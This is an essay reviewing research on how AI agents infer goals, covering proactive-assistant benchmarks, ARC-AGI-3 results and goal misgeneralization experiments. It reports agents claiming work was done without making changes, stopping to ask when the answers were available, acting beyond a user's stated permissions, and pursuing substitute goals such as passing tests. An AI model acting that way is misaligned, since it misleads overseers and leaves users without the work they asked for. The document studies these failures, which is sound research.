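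In the paper's solution, the robot assumes that the person has considered how it will react. Someone who wants the tall shape should start with the block on top, because that move fits only the tall shape and so ensures that the robot responds correctly. When the person instead places a block at the side, the robot therefore assigns probability 1 to the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies whenever each goal has its own signalling moves and using them has no downside for the person. The robot is then corrigible in their sense, meaning that the person can always redirect it.

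This works only if the person is actually signalling. If someone who wants the tall shape isn't thinking about the robot and picks one of the two good moves at random, half the time they put the block at the side and the robot confidently builds the wide shape. With the prior of 0.2, the ordinary robot is wrong in 20% of cases, and the new one would be wrong in 40% if nobody signals and in none if everybody does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the more responsive robot is still preferable because it gives the person more control. That seems reasonable for two partners at a table, who can learn each other's habits, but it doesn't apply to a developer who stopped work on a migration six months ago without knowing that an agent would ever read the files.

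### Finding the work that somebody owes

In an office, people's unfinished work is spread over mailboxes, chats and meeting notes. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find and finish this work. They simulated six months at a company, with employees, projects, business records and a dated history of events. They used this history to derive 120 tasks for 44 employees, along with the correct outcome of each task.

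The benchmark gives the agent one employee's workspace on one day, but no task. The agent first works out the employee's role and projects. It then searches the mail, chats, calendar and files and lists the tasks the employee still has to do, citing the record behind each. It can only read the workspace during these steps. For each task it correctly finds, a new session lets it make changes. The benchmark then grades what changed in the workspace, and an email counts only if it reached the right people.

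In one example, three training runs of a machine-learning model have finished, and a colleague asks which one to promote. Run B has the best score, but it was trained on more data than the others, and a lab rule allows comparisons only between runs trained on the same data. The agent has to find the request, notice the rule, and email the lead to promote run A.

Chen and colleagues ran 17 language models in the same harness, three times each. The end-to-end score, which counts a missed task as zero, ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. Five of the models show how differently agents can fail:

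| Model | Missed tasks (of 120) | False alarms | Score on tasks it found | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 12 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7 | 74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 127 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked half the tasks. The strongest models found nearly all of them and lost most of their points while carrying them out, especially in business systems, where the agent had to change the right records and no others. Across all models, agents fully completed 49.8% of the tasks they found. They stopped to ask or reported that they were blocked in 17.9% of cases, produced wrong or incomplete content in 15.0%, and acted on the wrong record, audience or channel in 10.2%. In another 5.3%, they reported the work as done without making any change that counted.

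GPT-6.1-Sol missed the fewest tasks of any model but stopped to ask in 41% of the tasks it found. This counts as a failure in the benchmark because the answers were in the workspace. On three tasks about a risk ledger, GPT-6.1-Sol asked for more material every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed all nine attempts.

The end-to-end score also overrates some models because it ignores false alarms. Grok 4.7 listed 74 items per run that weren't open tasks for its user, and nearly all were requests that somebody had already answered. The benchmark never carried these out, but in a real company, an agent that acted on its own list might send colleagues documents they had received weeks before.

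### What makes a task discoverable

The false alarms in AutoBuddy are a good guide to which cues matter. Of the 1,663 false alarms across all runs, about 60% involved a request that was already settled, 28% involved a request addressed to a colleague, and 13% involved only background material. To recognize a task, an agent had to find a request, check that it was meant for its user, and check that nothing later had closed it. The last check was the hardest. When agents listed a request that was already closed, they treated it as open 43% of the time. They rarely invented evidence; 99.6% of the records they cited existed.

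Most misses were also single oversights. The agent missed 907 tasks, 732 of them on days when it had found something else to do in the same workspace.

Chen and colleagues told the agent to look for direct requests, promises the employee had made, follow-ups and action items from meetings. They told it to leave out automated messages that create no real obligation. By that standard, a colleague's message asking a particular developer to fix a failed test before the release counts as a task, but the build system's notice of the failure doesn't. A developer's promise in the team chat to move the customer tables on Thursday would be much better evidence about the migration than the half-finished scripts, unless a later message called it off.

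The benchmark made the agents' job easier in two ways, though. Every task came with a request, and automatic checks ensured that the request stated what the answer depended on, such as the recipients. Every workspace also held at least one task, and the period the agent searched was chosen to cover it. An agent started by a forgotten scheduler entry can't count on any of this. It may also serve a whole team, and then a request to one developer may or may not be the agent's to handle.

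### Help that nobody wanted

An agent can do useful tasks that nobody has requested. *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, by Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a user with a half-finished shopping list whose roommate texts that they are out of soap. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

The paper's benchmark, PARE-Bench, has 143 such scenarios on a simulated phone. GPT-5-mini plays the user, who has to open apps and move from screen to screen as a person would. The assistant watches these actions and the incoming notifications, and can read anything on the phone. When it sees a way to help, it proposes a plan, and it can make changes only if the user accepts.

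The best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 42% of runs. They were also inconsistent. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts in 60.8% of scenarios, but in all four in only 18.2%. These models are older than the ones in AutoBuddy, so their scores are probably a poor guide to current agents.

Claude proposed something in 12.8% of its turns, and the user eventually accepted 78.2% of the proposals. GPT-5 made proposals more than twice as often, but the user accepted fewer of them (70.2%) and its success rate was lower, at 37.4%. The user rejected 7.8% of Claude's proposals and set aside another 17.8% to look for more information first. Often the user had seen only the first line of a new email when the assistant, which had read all of it, suggested a reply or a meeting. The same proposal would have been more welcome after the user had opened the email.

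The published rates don't separate tasks that the assistant never noticed from those it noticed but failed to complete. For Qwen 3 4B, a small model, execution was apparently the bigger problem, because the user accepted 63.7% of its proposals but only 18.5% of its runs succeeded.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human judges. Its 400 scenarios cover everyday matters such as travel, health and money. In each, something is missing for a future activity, an activity is stuck, something may go wrong, or the person could gain an optional benefit. The agent sees events up to a certain moment and can search the person's apps, databases and files. It then either does nothing, which could be the right answer, or responds once by reminding the person, preparing something or acting on their behalf. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models.

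Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.8%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 56.6%. Of the 3,575 responses that the annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the annotators judged 10.5% of all responses premature and 7.0% excessive. In 7.4% it wrongly did nothing, and in 2.6% its help was insufficient. (One response could be both premature and excessive.)

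A low rate of missed needs can therefore be misleading. Qwen3.8-27B never failed to intervene when it should have, but only because it almost always intervened, and the annotators accepted just 55.1% of its responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose not to intervene in 30.1% of cases. When that was the right choice, it had typically run about 17 commands first, so it had investigated before deciding.

Agents that looked things up also gave better reminders. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from agents that had read a relevant record or file and 40.8% from agents that hadn't. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moment and allowed for differences between models, the gap shrank to about 9 percentage points, which still suggests that reading first is worthwhile.

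The right action also depended on what the person had permitted. In one family scenario, a stored authorization allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. These details would have helped in most messages, but the annotator judged them excessive here.

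### What simulated users leave out

A language model that plays a user doesn't lose its train of thought, and Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user also lacks fatigue, moods and individual levels of trust. They found that the ranking of assistants stayed the same when other language models played the user, but those models may all lack the same human traits.

Timing is one of them. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and looked at when people turned to an AI model for help. They measured how unevenly these moments were spread with a burstiness score,

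$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between them. Perfectly regular gaps give −1, purely random timing gives about 0, and a few long silences between dense clusters bring the score close to 1. Real people scored 0.787. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to seek help, the score was only 0.166. An assistant tuned to simulated users may therefore misjudge how long a person wants to be left alone.

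*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked 30 people about this annoyance. They would accept correct help in only 26.7% of cases if it competed with what they were doing, but in 97.8% of cases if the agent did the work overnight, even when they would have to correct the result in the morning. This is encouraging for agents that work overnight. But the participants were reading scenarios, and may have underestimated how tiresome it is to correct real work before the first meeting.

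Privacy is even harder to simulate, because a made-up company has no real secrets. AutoBuddy's instructions tell the agent to open every message from a person in the period it searches. In a real mailbox, that would include messages from colleagues who never agreed to have an agent read them. Tang and colleagues took a screenshot every second, then used a model to flag sensitive material, let the volunteers review what to keep, and permanently deleted high-risk data. This was the right way to treat the volunteers, but as a result even recordings of real work leave out many of the moments when an observing agent would be least welcome. Nathani and colleagues would prefer the observation to happen on the user's own device, but the three models they tested that were small enough to run there succeeded in only 3.0% to 18.5% of runs.

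AutoBuddy and PARE-Bench also can't show how a person feels after an agent has acted without asking, because AutoBuddy authorizes all changes in advance and in PARE-Bench one language model gives permission to another. In a scenario from Oh and colleagues, a user tells an agent always to get confirmation before it adds a review session to the calendar. The next day the agent asks first, but on the fourth day it adds a session without asking, though the time is free and the entry is correct. Across such scenarios, participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by only 1.27 points when it went back. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants considered the agent's final action appropriate.

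Language models used as judges mostly missed this. Oh and colleagues also ran agents through ten simulated scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 days. Claude Opus 5, the most capable agent at the tasks themselves, went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52.4% of cases. The judges still gave it 4.60 out of 5 for perceived technical competence and 4.72 for how understandable it was, two of the five ratings that made up its trust score. Across all runs, the judges' trust scores followed how well an agent did the work much more closely than whether it stayed within the user's limits.

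## Experimenting to discover a goal

An agent that finds no useful traces of people can still experiment by acting, watching what changes and revising its guess about the goal. The ARC-AGI-3 games test this ability almost in isolation, because they contain no words, no instructions and nobody to watch. A player has to find out how each game works, and what counts as winning, by playing it.

### Playing without rules

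Each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do. The grid changes only when the agent acts, so it can think for as long as it likes. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers used only basic concepts such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

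In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent learns that it has won a level only when the level number goes up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model receives only that number and a text version of each frame, with no score along the way. Luck rarely helps, since the benchmark's designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They let the first level be easier because it serves as a tutorial, and in the game ls20 random play wins it once in 355 attempts.

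The benchmark compares the agent's action count on each level with people's. If $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the agent took, the score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the baseline is the median among those who finished the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$.

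Scoring 100% is harder than matching the average human tester, who scored 48% by OpenAI's estimate from the gameplay logs. The ARC Prize Foundation's finding that people can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one.

The models do get one important hint, because the standard prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." From this, the agent knows that a goal exists, that it can probably reach it, and that somebody arranged the board so that a newcomer could work it out. It can also assume that it's allowed to try things. The agent in the repository knows none of this. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether an agent can work out what its task is once it knows it has one, but not whether it can tell that it has one.

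### From a key press to a win condition

In one of the public games, cd82, the player controls a container that can pick up or pour paint, and the top-left corner shows a target picture. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the solution, which is to turn the container the right way and then dip it to recreate the picture. A player who doesn't know this could proceed as follows:

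1. **Probe the controls.** The player tries each action and compares the frames before and after. Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour or dip paint.
2. **Model their effects.** The player combines these observations into a rule that makes predictions, such as "the way the container faces decides which side gets the paint". It can check the rule by rotating the container, predicting where the paint will go, and dipping.
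3. **Propose a win condition.** The picture in the corner is a good candidate, because it shows something that the player could produce with these controls.
4. **Test it.** The player recreates the picture. If the next level begins, the guess survives. If the pictures match and nothing happens, the guess is wrong or incomplete.
5. **Carry it to the next level.** The player starts the new level with the old rules, but checks that the keys still work the same way and looks for anything new on the board.

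Opus 4.7 noticed what both keys did but never combined them into a plan for recreating the picture. It scored 0% on the game.

Bayes' rule is easy to apply here because the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A complete theory of the game predicts exactly one next frame, so the likelihood of what the agent sees is either 1 or 0, and a single wrong prediction eliminates a theory. An agent needs six tests to narrow 64 equally likely theories to one if each test rules out half of those that remain. In the migration example, by contrast, six months of neglect was possible under both hypotheses, so it couldn't rule out either.

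Determinism also makes it easier to choose an experiment. The formula for expected information gain in active inverse reward design applies here, with an action in place of the question and the next frame in place of the answer. Its second term is zero in a deterministic game, because an agent that knew the true rules could predict every frame. The most informative action is therefore the one whose result is hardest for the agent to predict, given the theories it still considers possible.

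Win conditions take more work to test than controls. One key press may be enough to refute a theory about what a key does, but to test a theory about how to win, the agent has to reach the entire position that the theory predicts will win. Even a success can fit several theories. If a level ends when two characters reach two outlines, the rule might require each character to match the shape of its outline, or it might allow any character on any outline.

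Systems can make some progress without any theory of the goal. The winner of a preview competition in August 2025 used a neural network to predict which actions would change the frame, and tried those. The system scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as exploring as much as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance.

### False theories in 160 replays

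In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to notice a local effect correctly but not turn it into a general rule, as Opus did with the paint. Opus made a related mistake in cn04. By step 23 it had found the right way to rotate and place a piece, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal. By step 60 it was mistaking changes in the top row for progress, in effect optimizing a proxy objective it had invented.

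Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. They interpreted unfamiliar boards as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several other games, then used their actions to test controls those games would have had. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, which is about combining keys, for the brick-breaking game Breakout. Here too, the models treated a habit from training as an inference from their surroundings. An analogy with a known game can still be a useful first guess if the agent drops it when its predictions fail.

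The third failure is harder to detect because the agent can make progress despite having a false theory. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports the character it was controlling. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus kept its theory, which turned into a fixed rule, "click each target to fill it". The run never recovered and scored 2.04% on the game.

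If Opus could win the first level about as easily with a false theory of the click as with a true one, then by Bayes' rule winning was hardly evidence for either and shouldn't have made Opus more confident. Opus could have gotten better evidence with a single action, for instance by predicting exactly which cells a click would change and then clicking. Trained agents can make a similar mistake about the goal itself, by learning to pursue something that only coincided with success during training.

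A correct theory of the first level doesn't guarantee success either. In ar25, Opus recognized by step 4 that its moves were mirrored, and used this to clear the first level. At step 227, in the second level, it discovered the new element, a mirror axis that the player can move. But then it started imagining rules about punching holes in the board.

ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never acted on this. In ar25, it mentioned the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

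This analysis is useful as a list of mistakes, but less reliable as a comparison of the two models. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers studied it in a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself more. The mistakes may also have come partly from the harness. OpenAI looked into the low scores of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. An agent in that position might well keep reopening questions it had already answered, as GPT-5.5 did.

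### Scores from March to December 2026

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, the kind of general rule that Opus 4.7 had failed to retain in ar25.

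*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory.

ARC Prize published its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, using its provider's harness, had become the first model to score 100%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

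| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness. It was probably the provider's harness, because the *Results* figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the one Faisal gives for that harness.

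Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. In the same list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. An agent's ability to discover a goal by experiment therefore depends heavily on which model its developers chose.

Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems with 72.56%. Its winning entry in an earlier round was a small open model that played each game by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). Its developers built that entry for this benchmark, so it is weaker evidence of general ability than the scores of general-purpose models.

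The best models also need few actions. With the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once they have understood a game, the strongest models generally play about as efficiently as people. Brute-force systems need much more exploration than people do, which ARC Prize had expected even of an AI that could solve the games. The strongest models are much more expensive than people, though. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

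### What the harness changes

Both harnesses give the model the same games and none of the answers, but they differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies. The provider's harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). The version of the standard harness that OpenAI examined in July dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

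Memory matters because the agent has to accumulate evidence over hundreds of moves, and its tests of the controls are wasted if it forgets the results. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with and without retained reasoning and compaction. Using them raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

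GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer example. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also criticizes comparisons, including its own, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison, on the standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

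OpenAI's 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% either, because OpenAI used the 25 public games while ARC Prize ranks models on 55 other, semi-private games. It's unclear which set is harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder.

A harness can also contain solutions that its developers found. In one variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness from Duke University and 97.1% with it. The harness's developers had worked on a few of the public games. In another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize therefore kept harnesses of this kind off its official leaderboard. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.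 That distinction seems reasonable, because a coding agent in ordinary use can keep its reasoning, but nobody will have hand-written a strategy for its particular repository.

Astra used what it remembered to plan its moves. In one game it noted the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a moving part. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to plan routes, handle combat, deal with the patrols, and check its predictions against what it observed. Opus 4.7 had never checked its theory of the click in ka59 against what it observed.

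### From the game board to the repository

The strongest models have now largely solved the problem of discovering a goal by experiment in a closed, deterministic world. ARC Prize cautions that its benchmark doesn't capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The repository differs from the benchmark in that nobody has built a single goal into it, some experiments there do lasting damage, and the agent's success depends on what the developers want.

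The procedure still works for questions that the agent can answer from the files. The agent can run the failing test several times to see whether it always fails, then run it on older versions of the code to find the change that broke it. It can also try the migration on a throwaway copy of the database, filled with invented records, where it can make mistakes and start again, much as in the games.

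None of these experiments gives the agent a sign that it has achieved the goal. If the migration runs without errors on the copy and every test passes, the agent knows that the scripts work, but it would get the same result if the team had cancelled the migration in the spring. In cd82, a player who recreates the wrong picture finds out at once, because the level doesn't end. The nearest equivalent in a repository is a developer's reaction, which may come only after the agent has finished.

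A repository also allows an agent to succeed without exploring much. *Task2Quiz* (January 2026) gave language-model agents tasks in simulated environments and then quizzed them about those environments. Success at the tasks was a poor guide to how well an agent understood its environment, and one of the main obstacles was that agents explored too little on their own. The study predates the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, so newer agents may do better. But the ARC-AGI-3 games also force a player to explore, because whatever it fails to learn in one level usually stops it in a later one. In the repository, an agent can fix the failing test without ever opening the meeting notes in which the team decided to remove the feature that the test checks.

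## How capable agents settle on the wrong goal, and how to test for it

An agent can have the wrong goal before it starts a task, because training may have taught it a goal that only resembles the one its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

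The agent still dodged enemies competently, and its reward had been correct, since only the coin earned points. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same moves and earned the same reward, so training gave the agent no reason to learn one instead of the other. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

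### Two goals that explain the same choices

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate the mechanism with a program that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores a flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight, and it searches for weights that reproduce what she chose. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The program happens to find 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked high prices and night flights. (The two new flights in the table are invented.)

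| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, nonstop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 5, nonstop, day | −5 | 5 |
| New: cost 9, nonstop, night | −12 | 11 |

With either set of weights, the program picks the first past flight, the one Alice took. She put up with the night flight because the alternatives had a stop, but the program has no access to her reason. When it has to choose between two nonstop flights, it books the expensive night flight.

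Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by how a model behaves in the new setting, so the model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want anything. It must be capable of achieving the intended goal there, but behave in a way that fits some other goal instead. They count a model as capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well, though they call this part of the definition provisional.

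Langosco and colleagues give a more mathematical definition. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a system takes through its environment. Either it is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, or it is a "device" $d$ that follows fixed responses without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior for each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little of the true reward in the new setting, but the agent explanation still fits its paths better on average than the device explanation. In a small grid world, paths that led straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, so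 for CoinRun the researchers had to judge the goal from the agent's behavior.

Both definitions exclude systems that stop working. For example, when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the CoinRun images, the agent could no longer play, which they class as a capability failure.

A badly written reward is a different problem. The boat in OpenAI's racing game scored well on its training reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its own once the coin moves, so a developer can often tell the two problems apart by calculating the original reward in the new setting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that they can also occur together, if developers write an imperfect reward and the system then generalizes from it in a way they didn't intend.

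### Coins, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Placing it at random more often helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the last fifth of each training level, their agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

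*CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information there. The new levels presumably helped because a coin in the middle of a level shows that the coin and the end of the level are separate.

In another game, keys and chests, the agent learned to pursue keys, which were only a means of opening chests. It moved through a maze, picking up keys and using them to open chests, and it earned a reward only when it opened a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

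Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such substitutes because they are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. A coding agent could plausibly learn to make tests pass for the same reasons. Tests return results within seconds, while the team may take weeks to learn whether a change was useful.

The way an agent fails doesn't always show which wrong goal it has learned. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall. To find out which, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stayed there, but this one kept running to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. Another part of the system, which estimates how promising each situation is, gave its highest value to being at the wall, so the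 two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same training.

### A misleading partner and a needless question

One of Shah and colleagues' examples went wrong without anyone designing it to. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. It got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. Over 100 test runs, the agent followed this partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

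The agent could see the penalties, because its past reward was one of its observations. It had enough evidence to conclude that the partner was unreliable, but it had never needed to draw that conclusion in training. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and achieved nothing. Competence made the outcome worse in this example, because a stuck agent collects hardly any penalties.

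A language model can pick up a wrong goal from its prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer works out expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Every sample had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" and answered only after the user replied. The prompt included an explicit statement that the computer gives the value when it knows all the variables. Gopher instead followed the rule "ask something first", which also fitted every sample dialogue.

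Another example had no separate test. An agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was still clumsy, getting better at chopping served both "chop as fast as you can" and "chop sustainably". As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. The agent's own success had created the situation in which the two goals required different behavior. Something similar could happen in a repository if an agent that simplifies code has already removed all the obvious clutter and moves on to code that only looks unnecessary.

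These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Training on the cases where goals disagree

If a few randomly placed coins can correct the CoinRun agent, developers will want to know how many are enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly and still do badly on the true one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, with rewards scaled so that an agent's total for a level lies between 0 and 1.

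An agent that pursues the substitute goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops when the agent's score is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the agent with the wrong goal passes. For example, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, training can't reliably reject it. If 90% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing and it loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss will be more than 0.45.

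Their remedy is to train against regret, which is the reward an agent $\pi$ misses in a level $\theta$ compared with the best possible agent:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

$V$ is the expected total reward. During training, a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and makes it practise on them. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so it gets many such levels even if they were rare to begin with. In this setting, a perfect agent would have zero regret in every level, so if training brings the worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, the agent's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in any mixture of those levels.

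Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 1% of the levels were distinguishing in the dish game and about 10% in the other two, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every game. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game with 1% distinguishing levels. The most advanced of them succeeded in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

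That last result depended on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level, and developers usually can't calculate that for realistic tasks. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in the distinguishing levels there, so the method underestimated how far the agent was from the best possible score.

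Training against regret could help a company that builds coding agents. The company could generate practice repositories in which passing the tests differs from doing what the team wants, and concentrate training on the ones the agent handles worst. But the method needs a correct reward for those unusual cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, and the company must be able to generate them. It also can't help an agent that has finished training and receives no reward in the repository.

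### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with a different object. For each of 108 such histories, they then put the agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects. The agent had never pursued most of these objects in training.

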